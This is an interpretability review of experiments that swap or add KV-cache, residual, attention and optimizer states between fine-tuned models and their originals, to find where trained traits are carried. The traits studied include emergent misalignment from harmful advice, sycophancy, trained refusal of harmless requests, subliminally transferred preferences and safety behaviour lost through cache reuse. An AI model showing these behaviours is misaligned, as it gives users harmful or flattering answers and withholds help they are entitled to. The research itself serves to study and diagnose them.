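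*Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) studied a model that reasons in internal vectors instead of written steps. It paired prompts that ended in the same input but required different intermediate results. Swapping the state at the marker that opens the reasoning changed the answer in 98.7 per cent of cases, and changed it to the source prompt's answer in 90.1 per cent. In the 8.6 per cent where the answer changed to something else, the swap disturbed the computation without transferring the source's result. A trait score needs the same distinction, because a reply can stop looking like the control model's without showing the trait.

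### KV-cache patching on twelve trained behaviours

Loos and Eberle tested both mixed cells for twelve fine-tuned behaviours in each of three models, Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3.5-4B and Llama-3.1-8B. In their experiments, the state is the KV cache and the suffix is the set of weights that generates the reply.

They chose three kinds of behaviour. The four *conventions* are answering in German, writing without capital letters, refusing harmless requests, and reasoning step by step when the prompt asks for only the final number. The four *dispositions* are sycophancy and three versions of emergent misalignment, which came from bad medical advice, risky financial advice and advice about extreme sports. They trained sycophancy on claims about geography and tested it on false claims about other subjects. The four *capabilities* are extracting records in JSON, parsing English requests into trees of intents,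 transcribing Georgian words into phonetic symbols, and doing the same for Hungarian words.

The source model supplied one of three amounts of cache:

1. All prompt tokens except the last. The recipient processes the last prompt token and everything after it.
2. All prompt tokens.
3. All tokens, including the reply. After the recipient chooses each reply token, the source model supplies that token's keys and values.

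At the second level, the recipient chooses the first reply token with its own weights, and the source's keys and values for the last prompt token then replace the recipient's. The probability of each first word is therefore the same at the first two levels. The extra effect of the last prompt token on misalignment must come from later reply tokens attending to its keys and values, though it may still work partly by changing the second or third word.

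Each reported rate comes from 43 to 150 prompts with 20 completions each. The original model adopted most conventions when given the trait model's cache. The weakest result was lower-case writing on Qwen2.5-7B, which levelled off at about 48 per cent. Dispositions also transferred substantially at the second or third level. For example, medical misalignment on Qwen2.5-7B reached 4.8 per cent at the third level, against 7.2 per cent in the trait model and none in the original, a recovered share of 67 per cent. Capabilities generally didn't transfer, although phonetic transcription did in part.

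The opposite swap mostly mirrored this. Conventions and dispositions largely disappeared when the trait model used the original model's cache, although removing sycophancy generally required swapping one of the larger amounts of cache. Capabilities mostly survived. JSON extraction and parsing fell at the third level, but 17 to 41 per cent of the parsing completions collapsed into repetition, so that loss may mean only that the swap broke the model. Repetition was rare elsewhere, and a judge model rated coherence on the conventions and sycophancy at 97 to 99 out of 100 on average.

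Loos and Eberle sort the behaviours by the two mixed cells:

| Trait cache, original weights | Original cache, trait weights | Interpretation | Behaviours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trait appears | Trait disappears | The cache carries it | German, refusal, lower case, misalignment, sycophancy; step-by-step reasoning on Qwen |
| Trait appears | Trait remains | Cache and weights are each enough | Step-by-step reasoning on Llama |
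| Trait absent | Trait disappears | It needs both | Misalignment on Qwen, without the last prompt token |
| Trait absent | Trait remains | The weights carry it | JSON, parsing, both transcription tasks |

The categories simplify some intermediate results. Lower-case writing on Qwen2.5-7B moved only partway in either direction. On Llama, a swap could add or remove less step-by-step reasoning because the original model already reasoned this way at a noticeable rate.

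Loos and Eberle suggest that, for conventions and dispositions, fine-tuning acts like learned steering: the trained model writes something into the prompt's states that activates behaviour the original model could already produce. Prompting supports this, since a plain instruction can elicit all four conventions from the original model about as well as fine-tuning does. The JSON task is different because it uses key names and codes that occur only in the training data. The original weights can't supply these unless the cache contains them. A cache could in principle do so, since other researchers have trained caches that match fine-tuning on reasoning tasks, but ordinary fine-tuning evidently doesn't put such knowledge there.

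### Extending the cache one token at a time

Three levels of cache give only a coarse idea of where the transferred information lies. Loos and Eberle therefore extended the source's share of the cache one token at a time. They kept the text fixed by using replies that the source model had written, and compared the recipient's next-token probabilities with those of the two unpatched models. Let $D_0(k)$ be the average Kullback–Leibler divergence from the recipient's probabilities to the control model's when the source supplies the first $k$ positions, and $D_1(k)$ the divergence to the trait model's. Their proximity score is

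$$s(k) = \frac{D_0(k)}{D_0(k) + D_1(k)}$$

A score of 0 means the recipient predicts exactly as the control model does, and 1 means it predicts exactly as the trait model does. Intermediate scores are harder to interpret. The score is 0.5 whether both divergences are 0.2 or both are 5, although at 5 the recipient resembles neither model. The score also doesn't show whether a freely written reply would have the trait.

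On Qwen2.5-7B, most of the change in score happened at a few positions. With the trait model as the source, the scores for German, lower case, step-by-step reasoning and two kinds of misalignment rose quickly within the system prompt, especially at template tokens and at the tokens of "Qwen,". The user's question added little. The template tokens between the question and the reply changed the scores again, and the last prompt token changed them most. This later change was moderate for most conventions and large for dispositions. With the control model as the source, the important positions were similar, but more of the change came at the end of the prompt.

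Qwen3.5-4B has no system prompt in this experiment. For conventions and dispositions, almost all of the change came at the template tokens after the question. Even when the trait model supplied everything up to the end of the question, the score was only 0.02 to 0.17.

The template positions hold the same tokens in every training example, so the model may have learned during fine-tuning to write the behaviour there. The results favour neither the hypothesis that the trait sits at the final token nor the hypothesis that it is spread across the sequence. The last prompt token matters a great deal for misalignment, but on Qwen2.5-7B several earlier tokens also carry a large part of the change, while most of the question's own tokens carry almost none.

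### How the training recipe moves a trait between cells

Most of these results come from LoRA at one fairly low learning rate. The loss of reliance at higher rates, already described for German on Qwen2.5-7B, also appeared when Loos and Eberle trained the other two models on German and Qwen2.5-7B on refusal. At a learning rate of $10^{-4}$, the model trained to refuse refused every time with the original model's cache. The trend was less clear for misalignment, and parsing, like JSON extraction, still didn't transfer at all.

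Full fine-tuning, which updates every weight, followed nearly the same curve as LoRA at learning rates about 7.7 times lower, and continued further along it. At $2\cdot 10^{-5}$, the original model answered in German 72 per cent of the time with the trait model's cache, and the trait model did so 92 per cent of the time with the original model's cache. At $3\cdot 10^{-5}$, the figures were 21 and 97 per cent. Thus the cache carries the German answers at low learning rates, either the cache or the weights are enough at intermediate rates, and the weights mostly carry them at high rates.

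Updating only the matrices that LoRA adapts, but without LoRA's restriction to small add-on matrices, gave nearly the same curve as full fine-tuning, so the restriction seems to matter more than which parameters training changes. Within LoRA, the size of the add-on matrices did not affect reliance at the standard learning rate. At five times that rate, the share of German replies that survived on the original cache rose from 10–17 per cent for the smallest matrices to 65 per cent for the largest.

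Misalignment under full fine-tuning followed a different pattern. The trait models gave misaligned answers 5 to 8 per cent of the time. When the prompt's cache was swapped, the original model gave such answers at most 1 per cent of the time and the trait model at most 2 per cent. Neither the cache nor the weights produced much misalignment alone, so this is close to the case in which the trait needs both, but the estimates are rough because the rates are so low.

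### Evidence from sharing caches between models

Engineers have run one of the mixed cells to save time. When several fine-tuned models answer questions about the same document, the original model can compute the document's cache once for all of them. This setup pairs the control state with the trait suffix, so it tests reliance.

Rajput (2026), in *Shared-Prefix KV Reuse Across Standard LoRA Adapters*, gave LoRA versions of Qwen3-1.7B the original model's cache for every prompt token except the last. The behaviours were skills in arithmetic and question answering.

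| Task and prompt | Original model | Trained model | Original cache, trained weights | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 8.4 | 54.4 | 49.8 | 90% |
| Questions, 2,000-token context | 42.7 | 69.4 | 62.8 | 75% |
| Questions, 8,000-token context | 43.3 | 72.5 | 67.9 | 84% |

The trained weights kept most of the improvement without their own cache, which agrees with what Loos and Eberle found for capabilities. The size of the arithmetic loss is uncertain, because the drop of 4.6 points had an interval from 0.4 to 8.8 and a second training run gave a drop of only 0.8. The original model also hit the length limit on every arithmetic problem, so its score of 8.4 may understate its ability and inflate the recovered share. Rajput didn't test the trained cache with the original weights, so these results don't show whether the cache would also have been sufficient.

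The finding may not hold for every trained capability. *PrefillShare* (2026) reports that a fine-tuned model's accuracy falls, and eventually collapses, as more of its cache is replaced with the original model's. Its remedy is to compute the prompt's cache with the original model during fine-tuning and train only the weights that generate the answer, so the model never learns to rely on a cache of its own. How much a model relies on its own cache therefore depends partly on the caches it was trained with, and a poor score in this cell may reflect an unfamiliar cache as well as missing information about the trait.

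Caches can also carry safety behaviour. Loos and Eberle cite Lin and colleagues, who ran instruction-tuned models on the original models' caches and found that most of the models they tested became more harmful. Reusing the values had a larger effect than reusing the keys.

### Crossing earlier layers with later layers

A cache swap splits the computation by position in the text. The same design can split it by depth, with the output of the lower layers as the state and the upper layers as the suffix. Zhou (2026), in *Same Targets, Different Computation*, did this with pairs consisting of a model and a version of it trained further in mathematics, instruction following or reasoning. These are broader changes than a single trait.

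Zhou ran both models on the same prompt until their preferred next tokens differed. The score is the log-odds margin between the descendant's choice and the original model's choice at that position. Zhou then swapped the residual stream between the models at every position, about 60 per cent of the way up the network. The upper layers computed their own keys and values from the swapped state, and all four combinations of state and upper layers used the same output matrix. When the state and upper layers came from the same model, the patching code reproduced that model's normal logits exactly.

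Let $\Delta_0$ be the gain from using the descendant's upper layers after the original model's state, and $\Delta_1$ the gain after the descendant's own state. The interaction is $\Delta_1 - \Delta_0$.

| Models and prompts | $\Delta_0$ | $\Delta_1$ | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMath2, mathematical prompts | +3.43 | +3.28 | −0.15 |
| Five instruction-tuned models, average | +0.76 | +2.44 | +1.68 |

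OpenMath2's upper layers worked about equally well with either state. The instruction-tuned models' upper layers lost more than two thirds of their effect when the state came from the original model. An experimenter who patched only within the descendant would measure $\Delta_1$, find a large effect in the upper layers in both cases, and miss this difference.

The interaction was 56 per cent as large at randomly chosen later disagreements between the two models as at their first disagreement. It stayed positive in all five families at every depth tested. Aligning the models' internal coordinates with a rotation left the average interaction almost unchanged, so a simple mismatch between coordinate systems doesn't explain it.

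The released models differ in too many ways to isolate the cause of the interaction, so Zhou ran a controlled experiment on Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B. Zhou trained two LoRA versions of each model to give the same answers in four formats: plain text, JSON, XML and reversed text. One version learned to respond to ordinary instructions and the other to invented codes such as "DAX". Both followed the requested format at least 99.8 per cent of the time.

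Using codes instead of instructions raised the interaction by 5.56 logits on Qwen and 4.18 on Llama, and the change was positive in all six pairs of training runs. This makes sense if the original model's lower layers already represent a request for JSON but not the meaning of "DAX", so the upper layers depend on the descendant's state for the code. Two models that behave the same way can therefore depend on their earlier layers to different degrees.

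The signs of the interactions were less consistent. On Llama, the interaction was negative in all three runs with ordinary instructions and in two of the three with codes. The experiment shows that a learned code makes the upper layers more dependent on their own model's state, but not that every learned code requires that state. Zhou also measured these effects on single tokens and didn't let the mixed models write freely, so the results don't show how often a mixed model would produce a whole reply in the requested format.

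### Swapping attention between stages of training

In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) applied the reciprocal design to a trait closer to sycophancy. They gave models multiple-choice questions with a misleading cue, such as "I think the answer is B", and measured *susceptibility*, the amount by which the cue raised the probability of the wrong option. They compared two published checkpoints each of Tulu-3-8B and OLMo-2-7B. The control checkpoint had finished preference training, in which the model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. The trait checkpoint had also had a final stage of reinforcement learning. On mildly worded cues, the reinforcement learning raised susceptibility by about 0.075 in Tulu and 0.074 in OLMo.

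Each checkpoint then ran with the other's attention weights $a_{pj}$ in six middle layers, but computed everything else itself, including the value vectors.

Putting the trait patterns into the control checkpoint moved susceptibility 73 per cent of the way to the trait checkpoint's level in Tulu and 62 per cent in OLMo. The opposite swap removed 72 and 61 per cent of the difference. In the notation above, Tulu has $R_{10} = 0.73$ and $R_{01} = 0.28$, and OLMo has 0.62 and 0.39. Both pairs add up to 1.01, so the interaction is close to zero. Within these models, the altered patterns and everything else that training changed seem to contribute separately.

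The controls complicate the claim that the middle layers are special. The researchers required in advance that the six layers move more than twice as much of the difference as any control set that avoided both these layers and the higher layers that read the cue. Tulu failed this test because random sets containing layer 17 moved 63 to 74 per cent of the difference. The researchers then noticed that layer 17 holds another important attention head. They drew twenty new random sets per model that avoided all the layers already implicated, and each set moved less than 30 per cent. This supports a role for a limited group of layers, but the researchers identified layer 17 on the same questions they used to test it.

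Gupta and colleagues also swapped queries, keys and values separately. The table gives the share of the difference that each swap moved in each direction.

| Swapped in the six middle layers | Tulu-3-8B | OLMo-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Queries and keys together | 0.72, 0.73 | 0.61, 0.62 |
| Queries | 0.50, 0.46 | 0.57, 0.54 |
| Keys | 0.45, 0.35 | 0.22, 0.24 |
| Values | 0.38, 0.33 | 0.21, 0.28 |

Swapping queries and keys together has exactly the same effect as swapping the attention patterns, because the patterns depend only on queries and keys. The separate effects of queries and keys add up to more than their joint effect, so they overlap. Queries matter most in both models. A cache swap doesn't transfer queries, so it could miss much of the trained change, especially in OLMo.

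To test the final-token hypothesis further, the researchers replaced the real query swap with a fixed shift in each of the six layers. The shift was the average difference between the checkpoints' queries at the last prompt token. In Tulu, it accounted for 0.51 and 0.50 of the trained change, as much as the real queries did, but in OLMo it accounted for only 0.23 and 0.24. Random shifts of the same length had almost no effect. The score depends only on the answer letter, which the model predicts from the last prompt token, so the final token might matter less in a test on long replies.

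### Crossing a training state with later training

The same logic applies to training history, with the state of a training run in place of token states. *Stored in Optimizer State, Valued by Later Training* (Xu, 2026, not the Xu of the persona experiments) studied *subliminal* traits in models with 135 million to 1.1 billion parameters. A student model picks up such a trait, for example a preference for owls, from a teacher's number sequences that never mention it.

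The state consists of the student's weights and two running averages that the optimizer keeps, one of recent gradients and one of their squares. Xu copied parts of this state from a run with the owl teacher into a matched neutral run, then continued training without the teacher's data. Copying only the average of recent gradients changed nothing at first, because the model's output doesn't depend on it, but it altered the weights and the internal states as training continued. Copying both the weights and this average reproduced nearly the full effect on behaviour.

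Xu then crossed the owl and neutral states with three later training routes on Qwen2.5-0.5B, two of them built to push in opposite directions. The average effect of the owl state on the trait score was −0.658, +0.008 or +0.658, depending on the route. Because the effect changes sign, no order-preserving change of scale could remove the interaction between state and route. Six ordinary training routes for each of seven random seeds also gave 29 positive and 13 negative effects. Comparing the two runs' behaviour at the moment of the transplant would have missed the stored difference, and measuring its size would not have predicted whether later training would strengthen or reverse the preference.

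## Adding a difference at every token

An additive patch keeps the recipient's own state, which a swap discards, and adds a vector to it. The experimenter can therefore use a difference averaged over many prompts and vary its strength. But the result is harder to interpret than a swap's because it depends on the strength, on how many tokens receive the vector, and on how well an average represents states that vary from token to token.

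### Splitting the difference into three parts

Run the trait model and the control model on the same prompts. At one layer, let $d_{i,p}$ be the trait model's residual vector minus the control model's at position $p$ of prompt $i$. Let $c$ be the average of these differences over all prompts and positions, and let $m_p$ be the average over prompts at position $p$ alone. Then

$$d_{i,p} = c + (m_p - c) + (d_{i,p} - m_p)$$

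All positions share $c$, while $m_p - c$ is typical of position $p$ and $d_{i,p} - m_p$ is specific to the prompt.

Take a single entry of the residual vector, with two prompts and two positions:

| Difference | Position 1 | Position 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | 5 | 1 |
| Prompt B | 3 | −1 |

The overall average is 2, and the position averages are 4 and 0. Prompt A lies 1 above the average at each position, and prompt B lies 1 below. The mean of the squared differences is 9. The shared part contributes 4, the position part 4 and the prompt part 1. Whole vectors split in the same way if all prompts have the same number of positions. These figures measure the size of the change in the states, but they don't show which part matters for the trait, because general drift from fine-tuning could make up most of $c$.

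The experimenter can add $c$ at every token, $m_p$ at each position, or the full paired difference $d_{i,p}$. If $c$ produces as much of the trait as the paired difference, a uniform shift is enough. If $m_p$ produces much more of the trait than $c$, the trait depends on where the shift is applied, as Loos and Eberle's results on template tokens suggest it might.

If only the paired difference works, the trait may depend on what the prompt says, or the patch may have copied the trait model's processing of that particular question. Adding $m_p$ together with the prompt-specific part from a different prompt of the same length would help distinguish these explanations.

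Averaging by position makes sense only where a position plays the same role in every prompt. With a shared chat template, the experimenter can match positions by counting forward through the system prompt and backward from the last prompt token, but positions within the question don't correspond across prompts. The first token needs separate treatment because in many models its vector has a much larger norm than the others and can dominate $c$.

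A patch can also add one direction in amounts that vary from token to token, which is a middle option between a constant vector and a separate vector for each position. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) uses this method to imitate prompts, with a coefficient for each token that brings the steered activations as close as possible to those a prompt would produce. A rank-1 adapter also adds one direction in varying amounts, so this patch would suit a trait trained with such an adapter.

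An averaged vector may point in a different direction from the difference a given prompt produces. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied this mismatch in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, using 100 prompted concepts and mostly adding the same vector at every prompt token. For each test prompt, they split the vector into a part along that prompt's difference and a remainder, then shrank the remainder. With the remainder intact, the concept appeared at lower steering strengths, but so did incoherent text. A constant vector can therefore work partly through components that the prompt's own difference doesn't contain, so its success doesn't prove that the trait model produces the trait in the same way.

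### When the patch equals a swap

Adding the full paired difference at strength 1 gives

$$h^{0} + (h^{1} - h^{0}) = h^{1}$$

which is exactly the state that a swap would insert. This holds when both models read identical text and the experimenter patches only one layer. It holds for any set of positions in that layer, because the patch doesn't change anything in the layers below. It also holds during the reply if the trait model reads each token as the recipient writes it, so that every new token has its own paired difference.

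The paired patch therefore provides no evidence beyond the swap. It is useful as a check on the code, since the patch and the swap should give the same output apart from rounding, and as the upper reference point for the two averaged patches. At a strength $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, the paired patch mixes the two states in proportions $1-\alpha$ and $\alpha$.

Patching several layers breaks the equivalence. Suppose one entry of the residual stream after layer 10 is 2 in the control model and 5 in the trait model. In both models, layers 11 and 12 together increase that entry by half its value, so it is 3 in the control model and 7.5 in the trait model after layer 12. The paired differences are 3 after layer 10 and 4.5 after layer 12.

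Adding 3 after layer 10 raises the control model's value to 5, and layers 11 and 12 turn that into 7.5, which already matches the trait model. If the experimenter then adds 4.5 after layer 12, the value becomes 12, for a total shift of 9, twice the true difference of 4.5.

The problem remains when training has changed the later layers too. Suppose layers 11 and 12 of the trait model together add 70 per cent to the value they receive, so that it is 8.5 after layer 12. The paired difference there is now 5.5. The first patch has raised the control model to 7.5, only 1 short of the trait model, but the second patch adds the full 5.5 and brings it to 13. The excess always equals the amount that earlier patches have contributed. If ten successive layers pass a difference on unchanged and the experimenter adds it after each one, the difference after the last layer is ten times its true size.

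Swapping at both layers avoids this because it sets the second value to 8.5 regardless of the first patch. An additive patch can do the same if the experimenter recalculates the difference from the patched run before each addition, but that makes it equivalent to a swap.

The KV cache doesn't have this problem, because changing the cached entries at one layer doesn't alter the entries in later layers. Adding the paired key and value differences at every layer reproduces Loos and Eberle's cache swap exactly.

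### Larger dose or better access

Suppose a constant vector makes the control model answer in German when added at all 50 prompt tokens, but has no effect when added at the last token alone. This result is consistent with the sequence-state hypothesis, but it may be due to the total *dose*, since the vector was added 50 times instead of once. The other possible explanation is *access*, meaning that later tokens may get the trait from the keys and values of earlier positions and make little use of those at the last prompt token.

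Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, derive an exchange rate between strength and number of positions for a single attention head. Suppose the experimenter adds $\lambda r$ at a set of positions $S$, and attention weights $a_i$ stay the same. The head's output then shifts by $\lambda \left(\sum_{i \in S} a_i\right) W_v r$. Adding $\beta r$ at position $j$ alone shifts it by $\beta a_j W_v r$. The two are equal when

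$$\beta = \lambda\, \frac{\sum_{i \in S} a_i}{a_j}$$

If the last prompt token receives 10 per cent of the attention that goes to the prompt, a vector added only there must be 10 times stronger to match one added at every prompt token. If it receives 0.1 per cent, the vector must be 1,000 times stronger, which would probably make the text incoherent. Poor access can thus be seen as an extreme case in which the vector needed is too strong for the model to work properly. Since attention differs between heads and between reply tokens, no single strength can make the two patches equivalent for all of them.

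The formula is approximate because the vector also changes the keys, and therefore the attention weights. Zhu and Zhu checked it on OLMo 3 7B with 100 prompts from HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests. They compared a vector of strength 0.1 at 128 positions with a stronger vector at one position. The predicted strength gave a smaller average error in the attention output than the other strengths they tried.

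Zhu and Zhu also compared steering only the last prompt token with steering that token and the entire reply. Across four models and five tasks, steering one token often kept much of the effect and did less harm to general ability. It also influenced the format of final answers that came after reasoning. The comparison shows that steering throughout the reply is often unnecessary. However, it involved no trained trait, and the vector was never added to earlier prompt tokens, so it doesn't test whether the reply can draw on changes there. Zhu and Zhu note that they can't tell whether the altered states or the generated words sustain the effect.

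*Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) compares adding a steering vector at the last token with adding one at the second-to-last token. Llama-3.2-3B wrote multiple-choice questions, and the steering was meant to move the correct answer from A to B. Steering the second-to-last token had a stronger and more stable effect. Since both interventions added only one vector, this suggests that position matters independently of the number of copies. But the study estimated a separate vector at each position, so the vector from the last token may have been less accurate.

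Four controls help to separate dose from access:

| Control | If dose explains the result | If access explains it |
|---|---|---|
| Put the combined dose on the last token | The trait appears | The trait remains absent |
| Spread one last-token dose over all prompt tokens | The trait disappears | Some of the trait remains |
| Add the vector at random sets of positions | The effect depends mainly on how many positions are in the set | The effect depends mainly on which positions are in the set |
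| Add the vector to the prompt but not the reply | The effect shrinks if most copies were in the reply | Most of the effect remains |

The first two controls require a definition of total dose. Fifty vectors of length 1 have a total dose of 50 if dose is the sum of their lengths, but about 7.1 if it is the square root of their summed squared lengths. A last-token vector matched by the first measure is about seven times as long as one matched by the second, so the experimenter should say which measure they used.

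Adding a very large vector at one token is also a poor test, because the model rescales each residual vector before attention. Once the added vector dominates the original state, making it larger changes little. Adding a small vector at many tokens avoids this problem, but it can fail if the vector at each token must exceed a minimum size to have any effect.

Adding a random vector of the same length at every token tests whether general disturbance explains the effect. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) uses a more informative set of controls for in-context tasks, though only at the answer position. It compares a steering vector at its tuned strength with the same direction at the length of the change the prompt naturally causes. It also tests the natural direction at the steering vector's length, an average of 45 changes from other prompts, a vector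 for a different task, and a random direction. Running these controls at every token would show whether a constant vector works because of its direction or its length.

### The constant shift left by narrow fine-tuning

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* provides evidence about the constant part from 33 trained models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. The models had learned false facts, harmful advice, a fondness for cats or a word-guessing game. The researchers ran each model and its original on 10,000 web texts unrelated to the training, then averaged the difference in their middle-layer activations at each of the first five tokens.

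They then added one of these averages at every token while the fine-tuned model answered 20 ordinary requests. When asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, the cat-loving model wrote about "cozy cat coffee". An automated agent received these replies and lists of words associated with the vectors. With five queries to the models, it identified the general subject of their training for 91 per cent of them. An agent without this material did so for 39 per cent, even with 50 queries.

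This shows that a uniform shift contains a lot of information about the training, but it doesn't test sufficiency. The researchers added the shift to the trait model itself, at the greatest strength that still gave coherent text, so we don't know whether the control model would acquire the trait from the shift at its natural size.

A further experiment on three small models trained on false facts tested more directly whether a model relies on the shift. At every token, the researchers replaced the trait model's component along the average difference with the control model's component. The trait models became worse at predicting their training documents. On unrelated web text, two of the three improved, while the third got slightly worse, by about as much as in a baseline test that replaced components along differences between random pairs of tokens. These baseline replacements generally had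 little effect. The models therefore use the shift to predict text like their training data, but the experiment did not measure how often they stated the false facts.

Mixing ordinary web text into the training data separates the shift from the trait more clearly. When the researchers added as much web text as false-fact text, the agents could no longer reliably identify the subject of the training. In Llama 3.2 1B, the false facts also weakened considerably, even with only a tenth as much web text. They weakened much less in Qwen3 1.7B and Gemma 3 1B, where most of the trait seems to have survived without most of the detectable shift. A large constant difference may therefore be partly a by-product of repetitive training data, and an experimenter who finds one still needs to test whether it produces the trait.

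The researchers also measured positions up to the 128th token. The most informative position varied between models, and later positions generally contained less information. An average over all positions can therefore hide a strong difference near the start of the text.

### Adding vectors to the KV cache

Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues (2025), in *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs*, add vectors to the cached keys and values of one token, at every layer, before the model writes its reply:

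$$K_\ell \leftarrow K_\ell + c^k S^k_\ell, \qquad V_\ell \leftarrow V_\ell + c^v S^v_\ell$$

Here $S^k_\ell$ and $S^v_\ell$ are average difference vectors at layer $\ell$, and $c^k$ and $c^v$ set their strengths. The researchers induced step-by-step reasoning without training it into the models. They estimated the vectors from pairs of prompts, one with worked examples that included the reasoning and one with examples that gave only the answer.

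Replies became much longer in all six small models. In Llama-3.1-8B, the average length rose from 156 to 297 tokens, compared with 175 when the prompt said "Let's think step by step". Accuracy changed less consistently. Llama-3.2-3B improved from 74.3 to 79.3 per cent on a set of science questions but fell from 68.5 to 67.2 per cent on arithmetic problems. Cache steering was more accurate than steering one layer at every reply token in 19 of 24 comparisons across models and benchmarks.

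Patching one token position can be enough to change how a whole reply is written, provided the patch reaches the keys and values at every layer. A residual patch at one layer leaves the cached keys and values in lower layers unchanged. If such a patch fails at the last prompt token, the trait may need changes at earlier positions or at the same position in lower layers.

Dose is still a possible explanation, since these vectors could be stronger than the natural difference. When Belitsky and colleagues varied the value strength in Llama-3.2-1B, accuracy peaked at about six times the average difference. That peak was only 1.3 percentage points above the unsteered model, so it is weak evidence about the strength needed to change the style of reasoning. They also found that steering usually worked best at the template token they had taken the vector from, which suggests that the position-specific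 part matters.

Keys need more care than values because the model rotates them according to position. In *Knowledge Packs* (Pustovit, 2026), adding a difference to both keys and values reduced coherent output to 27 per cent at strength 1. The differences came from pairs of code examples, one with careful error handling and one without. Pustovit attributes the failure to adding keys with incompatible rotations. A paired difference between two models on identical text doesn't have this problem, because both keys at a position have the same rotation. For a constant vector, the experimenter can average the keys before rotation, then rotate the result for each position.

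Adding the difference to values alone worked better. On a scale from 0 to 9, the defensive coding score rose from 0.60 to 1.93 for Qwen3-8B and from 1.47 to 2.47 for Llama-3.1-8B. All outputs remained syntactically valid. The middle third of the layers produced the full effect in Qwen and most of it in Llama. Putting the examples in the prompt worked far better, with scores of 3.67 for Qwen and 3.80 for Llama, so the value difference evidently carries only part of what the examples provide as text.

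### When the state changes more than the persona

If an additive patch moves the recipient's state towards the trait, the reply doesn't necessarily follow. Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *K/V-Cache Interventions Dissociate Representation Alignment from Persona Expression in Decoder-Only Language Models*, studied this with two prompted personas in Llama-3.1-8B. The source of the states was an anxious programming student, and the recipient was a terse nurse. (This is a different Sun from the weight-patching study.)

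They turned to the cache after single-layer steering at layers 24 and 28 failed to build up over time. At each step, the model's state moved back by almost exactly as much as they had pushed it. Much of this follows from the architecture, because a patch at one layer doesn't change the lower layers, so the next token arrives at that layer without the shift. Belitsky and colleagues argue that repeated steering compounds across tokens. That can also be true, because later tokens can pick up the shift in the layers above, even though it doesn't accumulate at the patched layer.

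Sun and colleagues mainly replaced cached states in different groups of layers. In the first version, the student's states came from a separate reply, so they also contained information about that reply's words. In a second version, both personas processed the same reply tokens.

The researchers measured how far the state at layer 28 had moved towards the student, with positive values closer to the student and negative ones closer to the nurse. They also counted words and phrases typical of the student, such as "um" and "oh no", per 100 words. The last column gives the number of different words divided by the total number of words, so a low value indicates repetition.

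| Layers replaced | Separate reply: state, markers | Same reply tokens: state, markers | Word variety, same reply tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–8 | −1.38, 0.3 | −1.09, 0.0 | 0.82 |
| 9–20 | +3.83, 15.5 | +3.60, 10.7 | 0.60 |
| 21–31 | +4.09, 10.5 | +2.42, 9.2 | 0.38 |
| All 32 | +3.96, 24.8 | +2.83, 3.3 | 0.57 |

In the first version, replacing layers 9 to 20, layers 21 to 31 or all layers moved the state by similar amounts but produced very different replies. Word variety was 0.77, 0.39 and 0.65 respectively, and the replies with all layers replaced included phrases such as "three months, three months, three months". The state's closeness to the trait model's therefore doesn't show whether the patched model will express the trait well.

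With the same reply tokens, replacing all layers still moved the state towards the student, but the markers fell from 24.8 to 3.3. Stricter counting explains little of this drop, so much of the earlier effect probably came from the words in the student's own reply.

The repetitive text also suggests a problem with the swap. Gao and Gao's proof implies that if two prompts are equally long, replacing every key and value at the positions where they differ must reproduce the source's normal predictions. The students' normal replies had a word variety of about 0.77, compared with 0.57 here. Either the prompts weren't properly aligned or the replacement didn't cover every position that differed, and this disturbance may explain part of the gap between state and behaviour.

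The markers are also an imperfect measure, because broken text full of "oh, oh, oh" can score as anxious. Each result comes from ten replies of up to 50 tokens to one question about sourdough.

Sun and colleagues also mixed the two caches at layers 9 to 20, which is the same as adding a fraction of the difference between them. They measured how closely the cached values resembled the student's rather than the nurse's. A strength of 0.25 produced 24 per cent of the resemblance seen with full replacement, but only 4 per cent of the markers. At a strength of 0.5, the figures were 73 and 21 per cent respectively. Two intermediate strengths are too few to tell whether the persona appears gradually or above a threshold. But a weak additive patch can substantially change the state with little effect on the reply, so an experimenter should test several strengths before concluding that a difference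 doesn't carry the trait.

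## Finding which positions carry the trait

If patching the last prompt token has no effect, the experimenter has ruled out only that position. In a 50-token prompt, the trait could still depend on just one of the other 49, so it is too early to call it "distributed". That word also covers several arrangements that have different consequences for removing the trait.

There are four simple cases:

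1. One earlier position carries the trait.
2. Several positions carry it, and any one of them is enough.
3. Several positions carry parts of it, and the trait appears only when all of them are present.
4. The trait depends on earlier positions in the lower layers and on a later position in the higher ones, because attention has moved the information in between.

In case 1, editing one position removes the trait if the experimenter picks the right one. In case 2, editing one position never removes it, because the other positions are enough to produce it. In case 3, editing any one of the positions removes it. In case 4, the same edit can remove the trait at one layer but not at another.

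### Sweeps that separate the cases

In a *single-position sweep*, the experimenter puts the trait model's state into the control model at one position at a time, always at the same layer. A *cumulative sweep* adds positions one by one and keeps the earlier swaps in place. The experimenter runs it once forward from the first token and once backward from the last. In *leave-one-out restoration*, every position starts with the trait model's state, and the experimenter returns one position at a time to the control model's state. Repeating the single-position sweep at every layer gives a *layer-by-position map*.

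The table shows what these sweeps would find in an invented prompt of five tokens.

| Sweep | Token 2 carries the trait | Token 2 or token 4 is enough | Tokens 2 and 4 are both needed | The trait moves from token 2 to token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single position: the trait appears at | 2 | 2 and 4 | None | 2 at layer 10, 4 at layer 20 |
| Forward: the trait appears on reaching | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 at layer 10, 4 at layer 20 |
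| Backward: the trait appears on reaching | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 at layer 10, 4 at layer 20 |
| Restoring one position: the trait disappears at | 2 | None | 2 and 4 | 2 at layer 10, 4 at layer 20 |

The two cumulative sweeps are most useful together. If one token carries the trait, both sweeps change at that token. If either of two tokens is enough, each sweep changes at the first one it reaches. If both are needed, each changes only at the second. (Loos and Eberle's token-by-token cache sweep always ran forward, but they ran it with each model as the source, which gives similar information.)

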